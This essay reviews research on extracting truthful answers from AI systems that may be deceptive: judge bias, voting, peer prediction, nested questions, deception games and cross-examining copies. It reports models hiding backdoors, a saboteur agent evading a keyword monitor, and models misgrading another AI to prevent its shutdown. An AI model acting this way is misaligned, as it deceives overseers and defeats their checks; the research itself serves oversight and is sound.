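Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any other model. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

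Goel and colleagues tested whether this favouritism extends beyond a model's own family. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, using the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

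In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A questioner who used Qwen2.5-72B to choose between the two models would pick the worse one. Goel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because they couldn't make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

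### A vote against the best single model

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. He took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

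The best single judge matched the panel on these items, scoring 71.8%, and beat it on two other datasets, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

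At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer but that voting fails to recover it. This figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge because each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing independently at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Comparisons with the best model also understate the value of voting to someone who doesn't know which model is best, and the researchers needed the correct answers to find out. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote did almost ten points better than a model picked at random would on average, and it beat 11 of the 15. A questioner with enough test questions on Colombian law could do better still by finding one of the stronger models.

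She can also require more than a bare majority, such as four approvals out of five, if approving a program with a backdoor would be much worse than rejecting a safe one. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose the number of approvals required and the other half to test the choice. This cut the average loss by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the costs of the two kinds of error, and the rest from allowing for correlations. Requiring unanimity isn't always safest. If models' errors are more closely correlated on bad programs than on good ones, unanimous approval can indicate a shared mistake, which makes it weaker evidence than approval by most but not all of them.

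### When combining answers helps

Voting has improved results on problems with many possible wrong answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small open models (three to eight billion parameters) on mathematics and general knowledge. Models that reasoned step by step and answered once were right 48.6% of the time on average. Taking a model's most common answer over several attempts raised this to 53.2%, and voting among groups of interacting agents raised it to about 56%.

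This seems to conflict with Li and Hai's finding that repeated runs of one model add almost nothing. A likely reason is that their models could answer only yes or no, so all the wrong runs on a question gave the same answer. On a maths problem, wrong answers can differ. If a model gets the right answer, 72, in four attempts out of ten and a different wrong number in each of the others, its most common answer is right even though most of its attempts are wrong. Taking the most common answer helps little if the model rarely finds the right one. On problems from the AMC mathematics competition, it raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

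Yang and colleagues improved on voting by looking at the reasoning behind the answers. Their method finds the points where the agents' arguments diverge, and another model compares the next few steps on each side. They trained this model on examples with known answers so that it would judge the evidence instead of following the larger group. The method resembles the search for the first step on which two computations differ, except that a language model judges the disputed step instead of rerunning it. It was about three points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it recovered the correct answer 65% of the time on a set of school maths problems and 82% on the AMC problems.

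Differences between models can also help when one learns from another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 15 tasks, the smaller models averaged 79.2%, while the stronger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% after this training. The stronger models gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed most.

This suggests choosing a panel of models that make different mistakes, but a model can also be different because it is worse. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the weaker, open-weight judges. Adding these judges made the votes more independent, but the panel of eleven was slightly less accurate on RewardBench than the three leading models alone. On a second benchmark, about the safety of answers, the leading models had less of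 an advantage, and the panel of eleven scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

### Scoring sources by how well they predict each other

Peer prediction, which needs no answer key, scores a source by how much its answer improves a prediction of what another source will say. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described the method in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people. If *a* is source A's answer and *b* is source B's, A's score is

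log Pr(*b* given *a*) − log Pr(*b*).

Suppose a program is equally likely to be safe or to contain a backdoor, and that A and B examine it independently and each reach the right conclusion 80% of the time. Before hearing from A, a predictor gives a 50% chance that B will report a backdoor. If A reports one, the predictor raises that chance to 68%, because A and B are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. A then scores log₂(0.68/0.5), or +0.44, if B agrees, and log₂(0.32/0.5), or −0.64, if B disagrees. If B is honest and the predictor assumes that A is too, A's average score depends on what A does.

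| What A does | How often it matches B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its conclusion | 68% | +0.10 |
| Says it doesn't know | Not applicable | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | −0.10 |
| Reports the opposite of its conclusion | 32% | −0.30 |

If B is honest, A does best by being honest too, even though nobody ever finds out whether the program contains a backdoor. If B instead reported the opposite of its conclusion, A would match B 68% of the time by doing the same, and both would average +0.10, as they do when both are honest. In a group of five, three honest systems would average −0.10 and two that reversed their conclusions would average −0.20, so the honest ones would rank higher. If three reversed their conclusions and two were honest, the three would rank higher. As in the search for a truth-teller, the outcome in this example depends on which side has the majority.

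Peer prediction also doesn't protect against shared mistakes. It can reward a source for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If A and B are copies that always reach the same conclusion, A's answer predicts B's perfectly even when both are wrong.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the method to written answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing another participant's. The expert only has to predict text, so it can be much weaker than the models it scores.

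In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones, without telling it which were correct. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly. The expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model in training. Four copies of Llama supplied the answers, and only one of them was told to deceive.

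Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its prediction depends more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer lowers the source's score more.

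The advantage was less consistent in other tests. When one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination of models. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, correct answers scored slightly lower than incorrect ones. Results also varied by subject. Averaged by topic, scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

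The theory behind the method makes strong assumptions about the other sources. Under the main theorem, no participant can improve its expected score by lying if the others are honest and all the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem allows different beliefs, but it requires a large pool of participants and experts whose beliefs are drawn from the same population, and honesty is then only approximately the best policy. Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their lies.

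Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models with one, two or three deceptive members. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deception scored lower than honesty when one member was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The deceptive members were following instructions to mislead and had not trained together to raise their scores, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work against models that had learned to collude.

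## Do questions about hypothetical answers work on language models?

A nested question asks a source how it would answer another question. Unlike peer prediction, which needs several sources, this method needs only one. On the island of truth-tellers and liars, it gets the truth from either type of islander. For it to work on a language model, the model must understand the question, predict its own answer to the inner question, and lie about both the inner and outer questions or about neither.

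Suppose the program contains a backdoor, and system A would deny it if asked directly. The questioner instead asks A, "If I asked you whether the program contains a backdoor, would you say yes?"

| What A expects it would say | How A reports this | A's reply | Is the reply right about the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (correct) | Falsely | Yes | Yes |
| "No" (correct) | Truthfully | No | No |
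| "Yes" (incorrect) | Truthfully | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes" (incorrect) | Falsely | No | No |

The liar in the puzzle matches the first row, and a system that misleads the questioner by telling the truth about itself matches the second. If A wrongly believes that it would be honest and says so, the questioner gets the right answer by luck.

Suppose A predicts itself correctly with probability *p*, treats both questions alike with probability *c*, and these are independent. Its reply is then right with probability

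*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

If *p* and *c* are both 90%, the reply is right 82% of the time. If *c* is 50%, the reply is no better than a coin toss, however well A predicts itself.

### Can models follow the logic?

Researchers have long used knights-and-knaves puzzles to test how well models reason about lies. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) introduced TruthQuest, a set of 2,400 such puzzles with three to six characters. In one, Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, Bluey claims to be a knight, and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. If Pinky were a knight, Greeny would be one too, but then Pinky would be a knave, as Greeny says, which is a contradiction. So Pinky is a knave and Greeny is a knight. Pinky's statement must therefore be false, and because the part about Greeny is true, the part about Bluey is false and Bluey is a knight.

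Llama 3 70B generally did best of the six models tested. With the simplest kinds of statement, it identified every character correctly in 29% of three-character puzzles and 10% of six-character ones, compared with 13% and 2% for guessing. Eight worked examples raised its scores to 60% and 20%. A smaller Llama 3 model made many kinds of error, including misunderstanding what it means to lie. The 70B model mostly went wrong when working out what follows from a false statement, which nested questions also require.

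Those scores are now out of date. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a model about a fortieth the size of Llama 3 70B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters. It got about 15% of such puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. The comparison is loose, because the puzzles differed and the small model was trained specifically on this type.

Researchers still use knights-and-knaves puzzles, and *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes a version with two characters and complicated statements as a challenging task. Scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, but a nested question about one fact should be much easier than a large puzzle, because it has four cases, while a puzzle with seven characters has 128 possible arrangements of knights and knaves.

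A capable model may still misread a question that looks like a famous puzzle. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was right 98.8% of the time on riddles but only 30.1% on questions without a trick. It used the inventive reasoning that suits riddles in 78% of the trials without a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 3% and scored 91.1%. A model might similarly give the textbook answer to the puzzle about the fork in the road even if the questioner had changed the wording.

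A model told to play a knave can answer the nested question as a puzzle, using the written rule it was given and no knowledge of itself. If it knows that the program contains a backdoor, it can work out that a knave would deny this when asked directly, and would lie about that denial by answering yes to the nested question. A model that deceives for its own reasons hasn't been given such a rule, so it has to predict what it would actually say.

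### Can models predict their own answers?

One early test resembled the logician's question. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) gave models a prompt and five possible continuations, and asked which one they would write. One continuation was the model's own, three came from other models, and one came from the original text. Hypothetical consistency is the paper's term for a model's ability to pick out its own continuation, and the lack of it is one of the two failures in the title.

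In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model to predict properties of its answer to a prompt rather than the answer itself. For instance, they asked what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would pick either B or D on a multiple-choice question. They didn't let the model reason in writing before predicting. They then gave it the prompt alone in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction.

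Without special training, models predicted properties of their own replies about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of prompts it hadn't trained on. Many of the properties have more than two possible values, so 49.4% is better than it would be on yes-no questions. But the trained model did no better than the simple guess on some properties, such as the third word of its reply. Models also struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories.

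Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to predict a particular word from the first ten words of their reply. The models were right 38% to 60% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

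Naphade and colleagues' claim that this definitively shows that models have access to their own long-term behaviour seems too strong. In the internals of another model, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they suggest that this leads to a more careful analysis. GPT-5.2 may therefore have analysed the dilemma more carefully without having any information about itself.

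Both teams banned models from reasoning in writing while making predictions. Naphade and colleagues did so to stop models from working out the answer first. A questioner has no reason to impose this ban. A model that can reason in writing could answer the inner question and then report that answer, which should make prediction much easier for short yes-no questions.

If a model can't tell what it would say, it will probably guess. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they could decline to answer questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to a hundred times the reward for a right one. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, though they got more than 10% of the answers wrong. But when the researchers penalised wrong answers in training, their small puzzle-solving model learned to decline most of the hard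 puzzles, and its error rate fell below 2%.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general?

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model has information about itself that an observer can't learn. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match, even though this training included no examples of self-prediction.

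Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore compared models with very similar ones, such as copies trained from different random starting points. They measured the probabilities that 21 open models assigned to pairs of sentences differing in grammar, then asked each model which sentence was better English. The answers and the probabilities agreed only weakly. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

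Later studies disagree too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict it better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage when they tested specific changes to a prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B usually misstated the range of a short function that produces random numbers, apparently because two of the function's inputs were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the errors from 26 in 30 attempts to one in 30. The researchers trained models to predict whether changes like this would affect their answers, and the training worked even on kinds of prompt it hadn't included. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B trained on each other's records, each predicted the other as well as it predicted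 itself.

The nested question requires only a correct prediction, which the model could make from general knowledge of how AI systems behave, without special access of this kind. But that knowledge is least useful for predicting a model that behaves unusually, as a secretly deceptive model may.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models mostly rely on general knowledge when they describe themselves. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour in different situations, then asked it to predict those rates. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates, where 0 means the predictions were unrelated to the rates and 1 means they followed the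 rates perfectly.

| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Lying under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.37 |
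| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general, and introduced a bias. Models given only a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. A model's assurance that it wouldn't lie is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave.

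These results concern general tendencies, whereas a nested question asks about a single reply. Blandfort and Pawar think a single reply may be easier to predict, because the model computes something about it while reading the question. A tendency across many situations doesn't appear in any one computation. They also found that training models to predict single replies made them better at that task but not at describing their general behaviour. Training on records of past behaviour could change the behaviour itself, so that the model partly described its earlier behaviour.

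### Asking a fresh copy instead

A model's predictions of its own answers can be badly wrong when it has to imagine not knowing something. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to make 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including these details typically raised or lowered GPT-4.1's odds of saying yes by a factor of about 47. The researchers then gave it the details and asked what it would have decided without them. Its odds of saying yes then typically differed from its real odds without the details by a factor of about 10,000. Qwen's predictions were also further from its real decisions without the details than its ordinary answers were.

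Asking a fresh copy of the model that had never seen the details did work. Christian and Mazor let the models consult such a copy themselves. When asked to estimate its decision, GPT-4.1 did so 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer.

A questioner can also use fresh copies, so she can actually ask the inner question. She could ask one copy of A whether the program contains a backdoor, and ask another copy whether it would say yes to that question. A truth-teller would give the same answer both times. A liar like the one in the puzzle would give opposite answers, and she should believe the answer to the nested question.

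This comparison has two weaknesses. A truth-teller that wrongly predicts its own answer also gives opposite answers, so she could mistake it for a liar and believe the wrong reply. If A lies about the program but truthfully reports what it would itself say, it gives the same false answer twice and looks like a truth-teller.

### Do models lie consistently?

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models that lie under pressure did so more often in some situations than in others. Ranking the situations by how often other models lied in them predicted a given model's ranking fairly well, so lying depends partly on circumstances that affect many models alike. The tests left out cases where a model's behaviour hardly varied, so the results don't rule out that some models lie almost always or almost never.

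The wording of the question also matters, because neither the models that lied only after a trigger nor the model that denied knowing the user's gender lied in every statement. A nested question would get the truth about the user's gender only if the model also lied about how it would answer a direct question about gender.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, studied reasoning models that lie for a purpose. They used 5,497 statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions to ask yes-no questions under three prompts. One threatened the model with deletion if it leaked the truth "in any scenario", another said that it could choose whether to lie, and the third was neutral. They counted a lie as strategic only if the model's reasoning acknowledged the truth and gave a goal that lying would serve. They also added to the model's activations a pattern associated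 with lying, which induced deception 40% of the time without a prompt that called for it.

A threatened model that simply answered every question falsely would give itself away on the nested question, but one that chose its answers based on what the questioner would learn from them could avoid this. Both would answer the direct question the same way, so she couldn't use that answer to tell them apart.

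No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether a lying model's answers to nested questions reveal the truth. Binder and colleagues asked models about hypothetical answers but did not make them lie. Mossel and Schrieber discussed the puzzle with ChatGPT, testing whether it could analyse a liar rather than questioning it as one.

A useful experiment would compare models told to answer every question falsely with models told to keep one fact hidden. Researchers could put the direct question and the nested question to separate copies of each model, then repeat both with different wording. They would also need to test the same models when honest, to measure how often wrong replies came from poor self-prediction. The nested question would probably work better on the models told to answer everything falsely, because their rule covers both questions.

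### What more capable models would change

Misunderstanding the question is the failure most likely to disappear. Models have become much better at solving puzzles about liars, and a nested yes-no question is simpler than those puzzles.

Self-prediction may improve too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted patterns representing concepts into the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" but thinks it may develop further. Blandfort and Pawar found that larger models were not clearly better at describing their own behaviour, though their data can't exclude a small improvement. Training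 and written reasoning are likely to help most with the short predictions that nested questions require.

A more capable deceptive model is more likely to recognize that answering yes to the nested question would reveal the backdoor, and greater capability gives it no reason to lie consistently. A developer could train a model to lie about both questions or neither, but its answers in training wouldn't show whether it would still follow that rule when it had a backdoor to conceal.

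## Can one AI system be trusted to report on another?

The searches for a truth-teller among adversarial sources assume that truth-tellers know which other sources are reliable and report this correctly. But a language model may be unable to tell that another model is deceptive, or it may detect the deception and give a false report anyway.

### How accurate the reports must be

Suppose three of the five systems are honest and two are adversarial. The questioner asks every system about every other and counts the favourable reports each one receives. If the honest systems always judge correctly, each honest system gets two favourable reports and each adversarial system gets only one, from the other adversarial system.

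Now suppose that honest systems judge each of the others correctly only 70% of the time, while the adversarial pair vouch for each other and accuse everyone else. An honest system now gets 2 × 0.7, or 1.4, favourable reports on average. An adversarial system gets 1 from its accomplice and an average of 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, from honest systems that misjudge it, for a total of 1.9. If she trusted the systems with the most favourable reports, she would tend to trust the adversarial ones.

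In a group of *n* sources, *h* of them honest, let *a* be the chance that an honest source judges another correctly. Honest sources get more support than adversarial ones, on average, only if

*a* > (*n* − 1)/(2*h* − 1).

With three honest systems out of five, *a* must be above 80%. With four out of five, it must be above 57%, and with 51 out of 100, above 98%. In a large group, the honest share multiplied by *a* must be more than half. The questioner could do somewhat better by studying who accuses whom, but if the honest majority is narrow, honest systems can still make only a few mistakes.

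### Finding the deceiver in a game

Researchers have models play games such as Mafia and Werewolf to test whether they can recognize deceivers. A few players secretly work together to eliminate the rest, who try to identify them from conversation and vote them out. The deceivers know everyone's role, as in Wildon's room, but the honest players don't.

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) ran ten games with each of three models. In each game, all ten players ran the same model, and three were traitors. The traitors eliminated one faithful player each night, and the survivors then talked and voted. On the first day, a faithful player voting at random among the eight other survivors would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time.

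| Model | Faithful players' votes that went to a traitor | Traitors who survived to the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% |

The first two models seem to have done better than chance, but their results varied too much between games for ten games to settle it. GPT-4o clearly did worse than chance. Curvo, who describes the findings as preliminary, suggests that models' ability to deceive may grow faster than their ability to detect deception. But every player in GPT-4o's games was GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show whether it was unusually persuasive or unusually easy to fool.

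*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could name the two deceivers in a Mafia game by reading the transcript. It read transcripts of 35 games, each with ten GPT-4o players. It named at least one deceiver 52% of the time, compared with 38% for random guessing, and both 8% of the time, compared with 2%.

Its accuracy rose as the games went on, but guessing also became easier because the deceivers kill only honest players at night. Anyone reading the transcript can therefore rule out the victims as deceivers. The last column of the table adjusts for this.

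| Transcript up to | Transcripts | Named at least one deceiver | Random guess | Random guess, excluding night victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 35 | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| Day 2 | 35 | 51% | 38% | 42% |
| Day 3 | 32 | 69% | 38% | 46% |
| Day 4 | 9 | 78% | 38% | 52% |

By day three, the detector still did much better than the stricter baseline, so it probably learned something from the conversation and the votes. On day one, when it had only conversation and one vote, it did no better than guessing. Kao and colleagues also conclude that models deceive better than people, because the detector did slightly better on 28 games played by people. That comparison is weak, since the models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's only six.

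*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 150 games of Werewolf played in Chinese by 12 later models. Five AI judges distinguished the deceivers, called wolves, from ordinary villagers with 61% to 70% accuracy, below the 80% needed in the example of five systems. The researchers didn't check whether any statement was true, so the judges may have been recognizing the way wolves talk rather than detecting lies. When the researchers told models that they were wolves but asked them to speak with a villager's aims, their language still became more certain and more emotional.

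An honest player can also look suspicious. In Agarwal, Rana and colleagues' *WOLF* (2025), the honest Werewolf players include a Seer, who secretly learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect someone from attack. Other players suspected both more than the werewolves, apparently because they often held information back. The paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in its abstract but only 324 in its results, so its figures are a rough guide at best. But the same problem could plausibly arise outside games, since an honest AI system that admits uncertainty might seem evasive to another system.

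Unlike the liar in the puzzles, deceivers in these games rarely state outright falsehoods. In games of Among Us, where a hidden impostor sabotages a crew, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified 91.2% of deceptive remarks as equivocation and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Detection rates from free conversation may therefore not apply when a questioner insists on a yes or a no, which prevents equivocation.

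An AI's replies may contain signs of deception that people miss. In *RogueAI* (2026), people interrogated AI agents and found the deceptive one in 56.6% of 415 sessions. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the replies found it 75.6% of the time. But such a classifier needs examples from known deceivers, and a model trained to avoid those features might go undetected.

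### Finding a saboteur from its work

An AI system that reviews a program can examine the code as well as what other systems say. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a test in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents work on shared tasks. Twelve agents developed a computer game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game, and the others could inspect the code, call meetings and vote out a suspect.

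Two saboteurs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each succeeded undetected on their second try. The other agents had built programs that searched new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 used a visual shape instead. The group caught four saboteurs, but that count overstates its skill, because one had announced its plan in the group chat and another had refused to sabotage anything on its first attempt.

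The group also voted out an innocent agent, GPT-5, whose technical problems had made it unusually quiet. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see the letters "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written, and every other agent agreed. A questioner who treated that unanimous vote as independent reports would have been misled. The test shows a saboteur adapting to a check it knew about, but it can't show how reliable the agents were, because it had few cases and no rate for random accusations to compare against.

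When the players are different models, they may vote against one simply because it writes differently from the rest. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing games in which the unusual model is deceptive with games in which it is honest.

### Reports that are too favourable

A model that can recognize a fault may still fail to report it. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on whether other AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The judges approved failed attempts three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and even for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. The judges overall relied much more on the agent's account than on screenshots of what it had done, so they tended to miss failures when the agent claimed success.

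A single mistake of this kind can invalidate the chain of reports that the questioner uses to find a truth-teller. If an honest system A wrongly vouches for an adversarial system B, and B vouches for its accomplice C, the questioner stops after two favourable reports and trusts C.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study of eight models, examines whether a model will misreport another's performance to keep it from being shut down. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a separate replication, describes two scenarios that test this. In one, the model summarises another AI agent's financial results and grades them from A to C. The results show steady losses, so the correct grade is C, which triggers a shutdown. In the other, the model marks 20 of the agent's answers. The researchers chose these answers so that an accurate score would be too low to keep the agent running.

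The models were given only a record of how well they had worked with the other agent, with no instruction to protect it. The record appeared in a company file, their instructions or a stored memory, and showed a cooperative, mixed or uncooperative partner. The replication found that models skewed their evaluations in the other agent's favour for all three kinds of partner, and more so the better the relationship. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct.

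The evidence for a bias is better than the evidence for any particular rate. The study's widely quoted figure of up to 99% refers to a different behaviour, not to false reports. For false reports, the researchers subtracted a baseline rate, so their figures don't give the share of reports that were wrong. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size, and its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

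The bias may not be loyalty to other AI systems, because the four models tested in the replication showed no significant difference when the agent was replaced with a human employee who would lose their job. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models in similar situations. Some overrode the instructions, some openly refused and some complied fully. So not every model will necessarily give false reports to protect another.

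Critics question whether such scenarios show what models would do in ordinary use. Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study of earlier experiments in which models schemed to prevent their own shutdown. The scheming almost disappeared when the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the work on peer-preservation, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. That answers this objection, but *Stated values, revealed habits* argues more broadly that many tests contain clues to the expected answer. A file describing a trusted partner, followed by a threat to shut that partner down, could be such a clue. The peer-preservation study lists role-playing as one possible explanation.

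Telling a model the consequences of its report can also distort the report when the model has no past relationship with the one it is judging. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three AI judges what their verdicts would lead to, and they became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons. They were more lenient even when told that a verdict would affect whether a model was deployed, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. DeepSeek-R1's largest change was a drop from 33.1% to 23.3% in the share of answers it flagged as unsafe. A questioner can avoid some of this distortion by not telling A what will happen to B if the report is bad, though an adversarial system may guess.

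### Questioning copies separately

The questioner could run two copies of A, prevent them from communicating and compare their answers, instead of asking A about B. Courts keep witnesses apart for the same reason, since liars have to settle on one story before their accounts will agree. Truthful witnesses can agree without planning because they describe the same events.

Suppose the backdoor is hidden in one function, and each copy invents an innocent purpose for it. If each picks at random from the same ten equally plausible purposes, they will agree one time in ten. If each has to invent three such details independently, they will agree on all three one time in a thousand. A yes-no question won't expose the lie this way, because there is only one false answer and both liars will give it. Cross-examination in debate also relies on questioning a copy that doesn't know what the other has since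 said.

But copies of one system don't choose their lies independently. They have the same training, so if she gives them the same question, they may follow the same reasoning to the same story. If their output involves no randomness, they are certain to agree. If each copy picks the most natural cover story for a detail 90% of the time, both will pick it 81% of the time, and they will match on three details at least 53% of the time. They can do this without exchanging messages or predicting each other's answers.

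Both copies can also leave the backdoor out of their reports, so neither has to invent anything. A disagreement doesn't prove that either copy is lying, because honest copies can make different mistakes when their output is partly random. It does give the questioner a reason to examine the disputed point, whereas she learns very little from agreement.

*If I have multiple identical AI Oracles*, a question on the Q&A network Codidact, proposes making the copies differ by giving one of them extra information. For instance, one copy would believe it was the only one, and another would know there were two. The person asking then points out that the second copy could defeat this by anticipating the plan and answering as if it didn't know about the other.

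This flaw affects any extra information that has no bearing on the true answer. The number of copies running doesn't change whether the program contains a backdoor, so truthful copies would all give the same answer. Lying copies can also agree by ignoring what they were told. She would catch only a liar whose answer depended on the extra information. She could instead give the copies different versions of the program, but she would need to know how the true answer should change between versions, which makes it a test question.

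### Whether more systems help

Different models are less likely than copies of one model to tell the same lie, so one proposal is to run many variants, with different training or instructions, and compare their answers. Some spacecraft similarly run three computers in parallel, so that two can outvote one that disagrees. Voting works well against faults that affect one computer at a time.

Suppose each AI system has a 10% chance of being deceptive, independently of the others.

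| Number of systems | Chance that at least one is deceptive | Chance that most are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

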